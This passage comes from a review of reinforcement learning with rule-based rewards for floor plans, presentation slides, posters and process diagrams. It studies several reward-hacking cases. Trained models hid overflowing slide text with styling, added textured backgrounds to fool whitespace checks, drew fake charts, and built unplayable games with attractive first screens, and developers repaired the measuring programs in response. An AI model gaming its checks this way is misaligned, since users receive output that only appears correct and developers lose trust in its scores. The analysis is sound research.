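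Selection also shows that the remaining failures cluster on particular briefs. The program always keeps the plan with the smallest overlap, so an overlap in the chosen plan means that all ten candidates had one. This happened for 13% of briefs, and for 10% even with 100 candidates. If attempts failed independently 26% of the time, ten failures in a row would occur only about once in 700,000 briefs. When all four plans in a GRPO group for one of these difficult briefs score zero, the tie provides no training signal. The overlaps are usually slight, so partial credit for smaller ones might help, although relaxing the gate in a similar way lowered scores in MusicRLVR.

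### The volunteers' comparison

To measure realism, Lara and colleagues recruited 40 unpaid postgraduate students with no experience designing floor plans and no knowledge of the project. After one warm-up example, each student saw ten pairs. Each pair had a real plan and a generated plan for the same bubble diagram, in random order and on random sides. The students chose the more realistic plan or called the two equal. A vote for the generated plan counted as +1, a vote for the real one as −1 and a tie as 0.

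The average was 0.028, or about 11 more votes for the generated plans than for the real ones in 400 comparisons. With that many comparisons, the margin of error could be as large as 0.1, so the students showed no clear preference. HouseDiffusion had scored −0.19 in a similar test with ten participants, but different people judged it. None of the students compared plans from before and after reinforcement learning, so the test did not measure the effect of the reward.

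The instructions deliberately left "realistic" undefined and warned that door positions were fairly arbitrary even in the real plans. The test therefore measured whether a plan looked plausible to a layperson. Someone living in the home might judge the same plan differently.

### Daylight, circulation and other missing terms

The reward has no terms for daylight, circulation (how people move through the home), escape routes, accessibility, structure or building codes. Lara and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding approximate scores for circulation and daylight in future. A plan could also earn full reward despite having several of the six common faults that architects listed for Yin and colleagues: a ragged outline, badly proportioned rooms, unsuitable room sizes, the wrong number of rooms, poor adjacency, and a poor order of access, such as having to cross the kitchen and bathroom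 to reach a bedroom.

Some of the faults can come from the brief. If the bubble diagram connects the only bathroom to just the main bedroom, the reward penalises any plan that corrects the mistake. Lara and colleagues did consider circulation when they chose their training data, and rejected a source of synthetic houses after finding bathrooms that served as corridors and bedrooms reachable only through other bedrooms.

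Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax*, have since used a score related to circulation as a reward. The score draws on space syntax, a theory that links a building's layout to its use, and measures how accessible each space is from the others. In real homes, the living room is usually the most accessible room, so the reward was the margin by which it was more accessible than the next most accessible room. Training HouseDiffusion on this reward raised the median normalised margin from 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.62 in real plans.

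The reward also had a loophole: a model could increase the living room's lead by expanding the plan. Without a penalty on excess area, FID rose from about 7.8 for the original model to 19.55. Adding the penalty in the same experiment brought it down to 8.59. A property designer and an architecture student compared 50 pairs of plans from before and after training with the full reward. The designer chose the plan from after training in 34 of the 41 pairs where they had a preference, and the student did so in 28 of 42. Two judges are very few, but their preferences link the score to suitability for everyday use, which the student volunteers' ratings of realism could not do.

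### Solving for a plan instead

Programs could produce feasible floor plans by search long before language models existed. A constraint solver treats the position and size of each room as unknowns and the brief as a set of equations and inequalities. For example, two rooms that fill the same column of a rectangular plan must have equal widths. Michalek, Choudhary and Papalambros (2002) describe early solvers that listed the possible layouts of a studio flat and a nine-room building without trying every combination. Medjdoub and Yannou (2000), in *Separating Topology and Geometry in Space Planning*, listed every workable arrangement of the rooms before setting exact dimensions.

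More recent solvers automate more of the work. *Automated Generation of Dimensioned Rectangular Floorplans* (2019) takes an arrangement of rooms, with a minimum width and a range of proportions for each, then generates the remaining conditions and finds sizes that satisfy them all. *GPLAN* (Shekhawat, Upasani and colleagues, 2020) produces several differently arranged plans from one graph of which rooms are adjacent.

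None of this needs training data. A solver that forbids overlaps never returns a plan with one, whereas the language model still does for 13% of eight-room briefs after ten attempts. If a complete search finds no plan, the brief is impossible, but ten failed attempts by a model don't prove that. But a solver enforces only the conditions someone has written down, so it may return an awkward plan when a pleasant one would also meet them. Yin and colleagues add that needs vary between regions and households, and that strict rules may limit variety.

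Lara and colleagues prefer learning because it can pick up plausible layouts from real homes without hand-written rules. That argument supports their supervised stage better than their reinforcement learning stage, because the reward is a set of hand-written rules. Their baselines do not include a solver. For higher-stakes uses, they recommend that a program repair the geometry after the model draws the plan, and a solver could do that.

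## Presentation slides scored on measurable layout faults

A language model usually writes a slide in HTML, which a browser turns into a picture. A program can render the slide and measure faults that the code does not show directly, such as a paragraph running off the bottom. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured four layout faults this way and used the measurements as the reward for training GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model from Zhipu AI. They also had people rate slides the model made before and after training, which the MusicRLVR and main floor-plan studies did not do.

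### Choosing the faults

Six annotators with experience in slide design spent about 300 hours labelling 2,068 slides for 21 kinds of fault, from misaligned cards to clashing colours. They also compared pairs of slides made for the same request and chose the better one. Pan and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts these choices from the labels. Layout faults had the largest weight, 4.43, compared with 2.49 for colour and style, 1.61 for content, and 1.60 for single elements such as images and charts. Within layout, excessive whitespace, visual imbalance and colliding elements had the largest weights. The team added distorted aspect ratio to these three because it was the most common layout fault, at 56.0%.

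The reward therefore started from evidence about which faults affect people's preferences. But it leaves out most of the 21 faults, including the most common, unsuitable image content, which had a defect rate of 80.8%.

### Four measurements of a rendered slide

A standard slide has a 16:9 aspect ratio, or 1280 by 720 pixels, but a web page grows with its content. The program opens the page in a browser window 1280 pixels wide and 10 pixels tall, measures the content's height, resizes the window to match and takes a screenshot. A taller starting window could inflate the measurement, because many pages stretch to fill the window.

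To find whitespace, the program converts the screenshot to grey and calculates the standard deviation of brightness in a window of 201 by 151 pixels around each pixel. Brightness varies more around text and pictures than in blank areas, so the program counts a pixel as empty if the standard deviation is below 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Because the window is large, ordinary gaps between lines and letters do not count as whitespace. The program also ignores the slide's margins.

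The program detects collisions using bounding boxes, the upright rectangles that enclose each element. It ignores invisible and purely structural elements, then checks for unrelated boxes that overlap, elements that stick out of their containers, and elements that cross the edge of the slide. Watermarks and corner badges don't count unless they cover the main content. The collision score is a weighted sum of the remaining faults.

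The last measurement is the distance between the slide's visual centroid, the average position of its elements, and the centre of the page:

$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{x-0.5}{0.05}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y-0.5}{0.15}\right)^2}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the centroid's coordinates as fractions of the slide's width and height. The horizontal tolerance is three times tighter because people notice a sideways imbalance more easily. Consider an invented slide with a heading, a block of text on the left and a small chart on the right, each weighted by its area:

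| Element | Size (pixels) | Centre (pixels from top left) | Share of total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 1120 × 80 | (640, 80) | 0.250 |
| Text | 480 × 400 | (320, 380) | 0.536 |
| Chart | 320 × 240 | (880, 300) | 0.214 |

The centroid is at (520, 288), or (0.406, 0.400) as fractions of the page. The distance is √(1.875² + 0.668²) ≈ 1.99, somewhat worse than the untrained model's average of 1.545. As a fraction of the page, the centroid is about equally far from the center horizontally and vertically, but the horizontal error contributes nearly 90% of the squared distance. Making the chart as large as the text block and level with it reduces the distance to 0.34. A good score doesn't guarantee a good arrangement, because two heavy blocks in opposite corners also have their centroid in the middle.

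### Agreement with the annotators' labels

Pan and colleagues tested the measurements against the annotators' labels and compared them with three OpenAI judge models, which were given the rendered slides. They reported F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged slides that really have the fault) and recall (the share of faulty slides that get flagged). They also reported ROC-AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen faulty slide as worse than a randomly chosen sound one. Random ranking would score 0.5.

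| Fault | F1, coin flip | F1, GPT-5.2 | F1, program | ROC-AUC, GPT-5.2 | ROC-AUC, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted aspect ratio | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Excessive whitespace | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Element collision | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Visual imbalance | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on aspect ratio because it accepted nearly every slide, including some that were almost square. The smaller GPT-5-mini did better on aspect ratio (0.54) and imbalance (0.47), but the program did better than all three judges on every fault.

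The collision result is the weakest. Pan and colleagues also report F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight, and the two figures imply a precision of about 0.42 and a recall of about 0.54. By the annotators' labels, more than half of the slides the program flagged had no collision, and the program missed almost half of the slides that had one. The team attributes this to borderline cases in the labels and argues that the ROC-AUC of 0.79 is good enough for training. That argument has some merit, because GRPO only needs to rank outputs. But GRPO ranks several attempts at the same slide, which is probably harder than ranking slides from different presentations, and the test did not measure how well the program does this.

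The programs were also cheaper. Checking 50,000 slides, roughly the number in one training run, would cost about $200 with GPT-5.2 and almost nothing with the programs.

### Turning measurements into a reward

Each measurement becomes a component score between 0 and 1. For aspect ratio $x$, the score is

$$R(x)=\exp\left(-16\,\ell^2-64\max(-\ell-0.04,\,0)^2\right),\qquad \ell=\log\frac{x}{16/9}$$

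The second term penalises slides that are too tall, the more common error. A slide 900 pixels tall has an aspect ratio 20% below the target and scores about 0.05. A slide 576 pixels tall is too short by the same factor and scores about 0.45.

Each of the other three measurements scores 0 above an upper limit and 1 below a lower limit. Between the limits, the score is $3u^2-2u^3$, where $u$ rises from 0 at the upper limit to 1 at the lower one. This curve is flat at both ends, so the model gains little from improving a slide that is already good. The total reward is the sum of the four scores, with a maximum of 4. A validity gate sets the reward to 0 when the HTML does not render.

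When GRPO adds the components before normalising them, one that varies widely can dominate the total. Pan and colleagues show by how much, writing the advantage of output $j$ as

$$A_j=\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,z_j^{(k)}$$

where $z_j^{(k)}$ is the number of standard deviations by which the output beats its group's average on component $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that component within the group, and $\sigma_R$ is that of the total. If one of four independent components varies three times as much as each of the others, its weight is 3/√12 ≈ 0.87, while the others get 0.29 each. To prevent this, the team normalised each component separately, using the GDPO method of Liu and colleagues.

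Both steps helped. Without the shaped scores, the trained model's collision score was 0.136, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.126. Without separate normalisation, 75% of slides had an acceptable aspect ratio instead of 85%.

### Gains in the measures and in human ratings

The training data had 5,704 prompts, each containing a request, background material and the slides made so far. For each prompt, the model wrote eight versions of the next slide. Pan and colleagues left out covers, contents pages and other simple slides that existing models already handled well. They tested on 1,032 further prompts and had people with slide-design experience rate the layout of a subset. The raters saw all the models' slides for a request together, in random order and without the models' names.

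| Model | Within 5% of 16:9 | Whitespace | Collisions | Imbalance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 | 3.31 |
| Judge reward, from HTML code | 64% | 0.053 | 0.161 | 1.754 | 3.31 |
| Judge reward, from screenshot | 45% | 0.049 | 0.106 | 1.472 | 3.35 |
| Program reward, summed then normalised | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 | 3.44 |
| Program reward, normalised separately | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 | 3.56 |
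| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extra training | 32% | 0.034 | 0.097 | 1.319 | 3.44 |

The human rating rose by a quarter of a point. Raters agreed reasonably well. About 70% of the differences between them were within one point, and the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.7. The improvement over the untrained model was significant on both paired tests. The lead over Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less certain. It was significant on a paired t-test but not on the rank-based Wilcoxon test (p = 0.067 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the trained model won only 52% of the direct comparisons. Newer commercial models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5.

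Raters said aspect ratio affected their judgement most, so the gain may come largely from slides fitting the page. But page size doesn't fully explain the ratings, because training on a judge's reading of the HTML raised page-size compliance from 36% to 64% without improving the human rating, perhaps because collisions and imbalance got worse at the same time.

Pan and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. Without the whitespace, collision or imbalance component, the corresponding fault became worse than before any training. Imbalance, for example, rose from 1.545 to 2.289. These increases are much larger than the drift in room sizes that Lara and colleagues' floor-plan reward allowed. Cutting a paragraph is an easy way to make a slide fit, but no component scores content and the raters judged layout, so the study can't show whether useful material disappeared.

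### The comparison with a judge's scores

The two judge rewards in the table came from GPT-5-mini, which gave each slide an overall score from 0 to 5. The version that used screenshots improved all four measures a little, but its human rating rose by only 0.04. Ties were part of the problem. In about 30% of groups, the judge gave all eight slides the same score, compared with 0.14% under the separately normalised program reward. A judge with a finer scale might have done better.

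Pan and colleagues also see signs of reward hacking, because the model trained on screenshots scored higher with the judge used in its training than the model trained on the summed program reward did, but people preferred the latter. The evidence is thin, since the two scores differed by only 0.025 (4.754 and 4.729) and the separately normalised version, which was never trained with the judge, scored highest at 4.771.

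There is better evidence that GPT-5.2 was a poor evaluator of slides. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with human ratings of the same slides. It gave its own slides an average of 4.15, the highest of any commercial or trained model in the study, while people gave them 3.08, the lowest of the models they rated. But GPT-5.2 was too expensive to use as a reward, so the experiment didn't test training on its scores. The results also apply only to these judges, which are no longer the latest models.

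*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), from Peking University and Alibaba, reports a second human test of programmatic rewards. It applied similar measures to whole presentations and added a score for readable font sizes. Three annotators compared 150 presentations per model from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version was which. They preferred the look of the trained version 77.1% of the time for one model and 82.4% for the other, and its overall quality 66.9% and 71.8% of the time.

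Surprisingly, the first model's total score rose only from 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5. The largest gain in AeSlides was in the aspect-ratio score, but this model's was already near the maximum before reinforcement learning. Perhaps training repaired a few badly broken slides that strongly affected the annotators' impression of the whole presentation. It may also have changed something the five scores don't measure.

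### Higher scores from repeated templates

The highest total reward in AeSlides came from a run whose slides the team rejected. All the trained models in the table had a KL penalty. When Pan and colleagues removed it, every measure improved:

| | Before training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward (maximum 4) | 2.94 | 3.35 | 3.89 |
| Within 5% of 16:9 | 36% | 85% | 95% |
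| Whitespace | 0.059 | 0.033 | under 0.01 |
| Collisions | 0.126 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Imbalance | 1.545 | 1.111 | 0.235 |
| Entropy | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.072 |

The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell by about a quarter. According to the team, the model abandoned most of the designs it had learned from examples and kept a few conservative templates. A symmetrical grid of cards, for instance, easily satisfies all four measures on almost any subject.

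The evidence for this collapse is the lower entropy and a set of sample slides. The team tried an automatic diversity score but found it unreliable, because it rewarded slides that ignored the instructions or clashed with the rest of the presentation. Nobody rated the templates, so people might have liked each one on its own. In that case, the main loss would be in variety, which other research examines.

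Other slide projects had mixed results without a KL penalty. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model without one, on a reward that combined rules with a judge's scores. A 200-step run on selected data went well, but a 1,000-step run on the full data ended in collapse. In *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation*, removing the penalty left the total score unchanged or slightly higher in all four comparisons on the main benchmark. On a less familiar set of tasks, three of the four totals rose, but the fourth fell from 3.62 to 3.37, and its aspect-ratio score fell from 0.75 to 0.58.

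These results conflict less than they seem to. The penalty's coefficient was 0.1 in AeSlides and only 0.001 in the Peking University and Alibaba project, so removing it from the latter changed much less. That project reported no measure of variety, so its outputs may have narrowed in the same way even though its aesthetic scores rose, as they did in AeSlides.

### Exploits and repairs to the measuring programs

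The model also satisfied the aspect-ratio and whitespace measures without improving the slides. HTML styling can set a minimum page height and hide whatever doesn't fit, so a slide with too much text appears to have the right shape, but the end of the text is hidden. To raise the whitespace score, the model added textured backgrounds or background images, which made brightness vary in areas with no content.

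Pan and colleagues repaired the measuring programs so that the tricks no longer raised the reward. They had found that explicit penalties made the model quickly abandon any design prone to errors, which narrowed its range. Before measuring the aspect ratio, the program now removes styling that fixes the height or hides overflow, so that the page shows its full length. Before measuring whitespace, it removes background images and blurs the screenshot to smooth out fine texture.

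Zhipu AI had already seen similar exploits on a larger scale. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the company's model of that name, describes a slide reward based on HTML styling, rendered geometry and visual features such as abnormal whitespace. The model cut off content that was too long and manipulated spacing to satisfy the geometric checks, and the developers again changed the renderer. The share of pages in strict 16:9 format rose from 40% to 92%. People preferred GLM-5's slides overall to those of the older GLM-4.5 in 67.5% of comparisons, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the reward.

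### CogEvol: rules for geometry, a judge for content

Some qualities of a slide are difficult to define as geometry, such as whether it teaches what the teacher asked for. Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2026), in *CogEvol*, divided the work between two kinds of scorer. Their models generate lesson slides and interactive web pages for schools. A slide's reward is

$$R=0.6\,J+0.4\,G$$

where $J$ is a visual judge's score for how faithfully the rendered slide follows the brief, and $G$ comes from rules about use of space, collisions, overflowing tables and the geometry of charts.

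The rules went through five versions, each fixing a flaw the model had learned to exploit. In one case, the model drew fake charts from styled text because the chart rules applied only to real chart elements, so the team added a penalty for fake charts.

A bug in how the program rescaled coordinates left the rule score with little effect, so training mostly followed the judge. At the worst point, the score for following the brief had risen by 0.46 while the layout score had fallen by 0.31, and 45% of slides had severely broken layouts. Once the team fixed the bug, both scores improved. For the larger of the two models, reinforcement learning raised fidelity from 89.3 to 92.2 out of 100 and layout from 69.7 to 77.5. Those figures come from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the team did not ask people to compare slides from before and after reinforcement learning.

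The judge's scores also produced ties. Tu and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the advantages so that a tied group would still change the model, but the noise contains no information about which slide is better.

A more serious failure involved interactive pages, where the original reward relied on screenshots. The model learned to produce unplayable games with attractive opening screens. The team then added a program that opens each page in a browser, operates the controls and checks whether anything changes. A page now scores zero if none of its controls work. Under this stricter test, the larger model trained on the old reward scored 18.8 out of 100 for games, and the version trained on the new reward scored 57.6. The screenshot judge did not detect most of the decline during training, recording a fall of 9.7 points when the new test found one of about 36.

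### Whether exploits of explicit measures are easier to diagnose

Pan and colleagues argue that exploits of explicit measures are usually "diagnosable and correctable", whereas a judge model is more opaque. The case for correction is strong because each measure is a short procedure. A developer who sees hidden text on a slide can trace the high score to the way the program reads page height, change that step, and re-score old slides to check that the trick no longer works. The developer can't trace a judge model's preference for certain slides to a single line of code.

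The score alone doesn't show whether a model is exploiting it. A cropped slide and a well-edited one can receive the same mark for aspect ratio, so someone still has to look at the slides. Developers may also have missed some exploits. CogEvol's coordinate bug, in an ordinary program, damaged layouts over several early rounds of training before the team fixed it.

Problems with CogEvol's judges could also be diagnosed. The team traced the unplayable games to the reward by listing what the reward measured and finding that no component tested whether a game responded to input. It confirmed the cause by retraining a smaller model from the same starting point on the same data, changing only the reward. Game scores had fallen 12.1 points under the old reward and rose 5.8 under the new one. The judges also improved when the team rewrote their instructions to describe what each score should mean.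 Their rank correlation with human ratings on 128 interactive pages rose from 0.67 to 0.74. That is far above GPT-5.2's 0.22 on slides, but the pages came from two very different models and probably varied more in quality, which makes ranking easier.

Explicit measures are therefore easier to repair than judges, but there is little evidence that their exploits are easier to find. The argument about repair doesn't apply to the template collapse in AeSlides, because there was no faulty measurement to correct. The repetitive slides did fit the page, fill it, avoid most collisions and balance their elements.

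## Posters and process diagrams scored by weighted design rules

A poster request often contains little that a program can check. The client supplies a photograph, a logo and some text, and wants them arranged well. Whoever writes the reward has to choose rules for good arrangement and decide how much each one counts. Li, Petrangeli and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Pixels to Policies* for LaySPA, a method for training a language model to place elements on a background image.

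### LaySPA's rules and weights

A separate program finds the image's salient regions (the parts that draw the eye, such as a face or a product) and converts them to boxes, so the model never receives the image itself. The model receives a list of elements with blank positions and sizes, and fills them in. The elements are text, logos, underlays (panels that sit behind text) and, in one of two datasets, embellishments.

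The team's first paper on the method, *LLMs as Layout Designers* (Li, Petrangeli and colleagues, 2025), gives the weights:

$$R = 0.1\,F + 0.8\,Q + 0.1\,U$$

$F$ scores the format, giving an output 0.1 if it lacks either the written reasoning or the layout, 0.2 if the program can't parse the layout, 0.5 if the elements are of the wrong types or number, and 1 if the format is correct. Leaving out the logo lowers $F$ from 1 to 0.5, which takes only 0.05 off the total reward, and a poster with fewer elements has fewer possible collisions. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this by leaving elements out, since its average format score rose to 0.998.

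$U$ measures how closely each element's box matches the one in a human-made poster. The team gave it a low weight to leave room for variety. Most of the reward comes from $Q$, which combines five component scores:

| Component | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Little overlap between elements that should stay apart, or between elements and salient regions |
| Alignment | Element centres near the middle of the canvas and near one another |
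| Distribution | Element centres spread widely, with many cells of a 3 × 3 grid occupied |
| Spacing | Equal vertical distances between neighbouring centres |
| Underlays | Each underlay matches exactly one text box in position and size |

The overlap rule depends on what the boxes contain. Text on a logo lowers the collision score, while text on its own underlay does not, and a close match even raises the underlay score. For two boxes $a$ and $b$ that should stay apart, the collision score is

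$$S(a,b)=1-\frac{\text{area}(a\cap b)}{\text{area}(a\cup b)}$$

The fraction is called intersection over union (IoU). It gives only a small penalty when a large element covers a much smaller one. If an 800 × 150 headline completely covers a 100 × 100 logo, the shared area is 10,000 square pixels and the combined area is 120,000, so the IoU is 0.08 and the score is 0.92. Two 100 × 100 boxes that half overlap score 0.67, although both may remain partly readable.

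The other rules reflect a particular taste. Alignment compares centres, so a column of text with a neat left edge loses credit if the lines have different lengths. Spacing favours evenly spaced elements over grouped ones. A poster with its headline 10% of the way down and three lines of details at 70%, 80% and 90% scores about 0.22 for spacing, whereas four evenly spaced elements score 1. Alignment rewards centres that are close together, which conflicts with distribution's reward for centres that are far apart. The balance between them depends on weights inside $Q$ that Li and colleagues do not state. In the prompt, Li and colleagues also tell the model to favour centred layouts, even spacing and symmetry.

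### Results without human raters

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 200 steps, using 3,000 posters from each dataset. They report that on the CGL dataset, the collision rate fell from 0.692 to 0.431, while alignment rose from 0.319 to 0.597 and spacing from 0.326 to 0.569. Training rewarded these same properties, so the gains show that the model learned the rules but don't show that the rules are good.

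Three measures from earlier poster research are somewhat more independent:

| CGL posters | Overlap (lower is better) | Underlay support (higher is better) | Salient area covered (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 0.0003 | 0.993 | 0.138 |
| PosterLlama | 0.0024 | 0.992 | 0.148 |
| Qwen with LaySPA | 0.0257 | 0.699 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0365 | 0.587 | 0.159 |
| Qwen before training | 0.0474 | 0.573 | 0.162 |

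Li and colleagues call the result comparable to specialised layout generators. That is fair for salient areas, but LaySPA's overlap is still about ten times that of PosterLlama, a specialised model that takes the image as input and was trained on the full dataset. The study had no human raters, so its claims about harmony and visual quality rest on these measures and the team's reading of sample posters.

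The team also tried four sets of weights. The version with a weight of 0.8 on $Q$ did best overall, and a version with 0.8 on the match to human-made posters did worse. But the comparison measured collisions, alignment, spacing and distribution, which are all parts of $Q$, so a model trained mostly on $Q$ should do well on them whether or not its posters look better.

### Closeness to one reference poster

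Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PosterCopilot*, made the opposite choice. After supervised training on 160,000 posters, they ran GRPO with a reward that compares every element with its place in one human-made reference. Four scores, each from 0 to 10, cover position, size, aspect ratio and readable format:

$$R = r_{\text{pos}} + 0.6\,r_{\text{size}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{ratio}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

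The maximum is 30. For position, the program calculates

$$d=\text{IoU}-\frac{\rho^2}{c^2}$$

for each element, where $\rho$ is the distance between the centres of the generated and reference boxes, and $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both. It averages $d$ over the elements and rescales the result, so that $r_{\text{pos}} = 5(1+\bar d)$.

In an invented example, the reference poster has a 1000 × 1000 pixel canvas with a headline across the top, a 400 × 600 photograph on the left and a 400 × 600 block of text on the right, 100 pixels apart. One alternative swaps the photograph and the text. Another only moves the photograph 150 pixels to the right, so it overlaps the text by 50 pixels.

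| | Reference | Sides swapped | Photograph runs into text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average $d$ | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Position score | 10 | 5.95 | 9.03 |
| Size, aspect ratio and format | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total reward | 30 | 25.95 | 29.03 |

The swapped poster may be just as good as the reference, but it loses four points, while the poster with a visible collision loses less than one. If both appeared in the same GRPO group, training would favour the one with the collision. Enlarging the photograph in the swapped poster would lose it more points for size.

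Aspect ratio is a better target for this kind of comparison. PosterCopilot arranges finished images, including text rendered as images, so a box with the wrong proportions stretches its contents. The reference proportions are therefore close to a correct answer. The results fit this explanation. Reference-based training cut the measure of distorted proportions from 0.699 to 0.061, but the average IoU with the reference rose only from 0.311 to 0.347, so the model was not closely copying the reference layouts.

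Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is only one of many good solutions, and they show three attractive posters for one request with IoUs of 0.87, 0.43 and 0.21. In a final stage on 1,000 examples, they drop the geometric scores. They instead reward the model for valid format and for the rating that VisualQuality-R1, a judge model for image quality, gives the rendered poster. IoU fell to 0.342, while distortion improved again, to 0.045.

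Fifteen raters, some of them professional designers, compared the training stages on ten posters, a small sample. They gave higher marks for layout after the reference-based stage and for visual appeal after the final one. In a separate comparison with six other systems, more than 40 evaluators with design backgrounds gave 750 judgements, and PosterCopilot's average win rate was over 74%. This supports the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed and how much the large training set did. The final stage replaces a narrow, explicit target with a learned one, and Wei and colleagues list the lack of an aesthetic scorer made for posters as a limitation.

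### Overlap, alignment and designers' preferences

Researchers scored layouts by overlap and alignment before using these scores as training rewards. *LayoutPrompter* (2023) ranked a model's candidate layouts by a weighted sum of alignment, overlap and similarity to real layouts, then returned the top-ranked one. If such scores capture design quality, professional work should at least score higher than generated work.

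In the LaySPA comparison, the human-made posters have the least overlap on both datasets. Underlay support is a less reliable measure, since PosterLlama scores 0.9998 on the second dataset and the human-made posters score 0.9974. LaySPA's prompt also forbids covering any salient region, but the human-made posters have coverage scores of 0.138 and 0.183. Some of this may come from errors in detecting the regions, though designers do set text across photographs on purpose.

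People don't always prefer the designs with the least overlap. In *Human-aware Design Generation* (2026), which adds pictures of people to graphic designs, a general multimodal model produced the least overlap, less than real designs have. Participants in a user study chose its designs as the most attractive 22.5% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the paper's own method, whose overlap score of 209 almost equalled the real designs' 210. The methods differed in other ways too, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

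However, participants consistently preferred document and magazine pages after *LayoutRectifier* (2025) adjusted the finished layouts to reduce misalignment and unwanted overlap. The rules may work better on such pages because paragraphs and figures there rarely need to overlap, whereas layering is common in poster design.

Learned scorers can also disagree with the geometric measures. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Improving*, argue that rules can't fully capture visual balance, readability and harmony between text and image. They trained a reward model to rank human-made layouts above generated ones, and generated ones above deliberately damaged copies. They then used it, along with checks on text accuracy, to train a model that places text on images and revises its work after seeing it rendered. One variant skipped the stage of imitating examples. On a public set of designs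 called Crello, *Seeing is Improving* reports these results:

| | Misalignment | Overlap | Learned layout score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.555 |
| Without the imitation stage | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.348 |

The variant scores better than the full method on both geometric measures but clearly worse on the learned score. The learned score is weaker evidence here because it was also the training reward. Sixteen people rated the full method best for overall aesthetics against other systems, but they did not compare it with this variant.

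These comparisons measure agreement less directly than the test of slide faults against annotators' labels. Together they suggest that geometric scores are useful for catching mistakes but poor at distinguishing them from deliberate choices. The evaluation in *PLAYGROUND* (2026), a paper on generating designs in stages, reflects this limit. Its judge model counts overlap and misalignment only when they affect the visible composition, and the paper also reports rule-based measures.

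### Changing the weights for process diagrams

Even with well-chosen rules, someone has to set the weights. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much they matter. Their models turn a written description of a business procedure into a diagram in BPMN, a standard notation for flowcharts. A program gives each diagram three scores between 0 and 1:

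- The syntactic score averages 16 rules of the notation, such as having a start event and a matching join for every split.
- The pragmatic score averages 15 measures of how easy the diagram should be to read, including its size and density.
- The semantic score averages seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

The semantic score has the same weakness as PosterCopilot's reward, since it may mark down a correct diagram with a different structure. The pragmatic score favours small, simple diagrams. The reward is

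$$R=\begin{cases}\sum_k w_k s_k & \text{for a valid diagram}\\ p & \text{for an invalid one}\end{cases}$$

where the $s_k$ are the three scores and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1.

The team compared six versions. Two are separate implementations of the same formula, with equal weights and $p=-1$. A third sets $p=0$. The other three keep the penalty and give one score a weight of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. All the models first learned from example diagrams. The later training used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole outputs instead of single tokens. Each cell below gives the average syntactic, pragmatic and semantic scores over valid diagrams, then the number of valid diagrams out of 105.

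| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 0.824, 0.794, 0.561 (36) | 0.869, 0.807, 0.595 (78) |
| Equal, first program | 0.869, 0.923, 0.592 (101) | 0.876, 0.922, 0.584 (101) |
| Equal, second program | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 (102) | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 (101) |
| Equal, no penalty | 0.917, 0.931, 0.594 (99) | 0.750, 0.964, 0.547 (104) |
| Syntactic emphasis | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 (82) | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 (99) |
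| Pragmatic emphasis | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 (82) | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 (102) |
| Semantic emphasis | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 (38) | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 (92) |

With equal weights, the models produced far more valid diagrams, and pragmatic scores rose substantially. Semantic scores rose slightly for Llama and did not change significantly for Qwen. Nobody rated the diagrams, so it is unclear whether readers would find them easier to follow.

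Extra weight often failed to raise the score it favoured. Llama's syntactic score was lowest when syntax had the most weight. In paired comparisons with the second equal-weight run, emphasising meaning raised Qwen's pragmatic score by 0.038 but lowered its syntactic score by 0.071 and its semantic score by 0.019. Emphasising readability raised the pragmatic and semantic scores by about 0.02 each but lowered the syntactic score by 0.079. Rombach and colleagues suggest that simplifying a diagram is the easiest way to gain reward, so training moves towards simpler diagrams whatever the weights.

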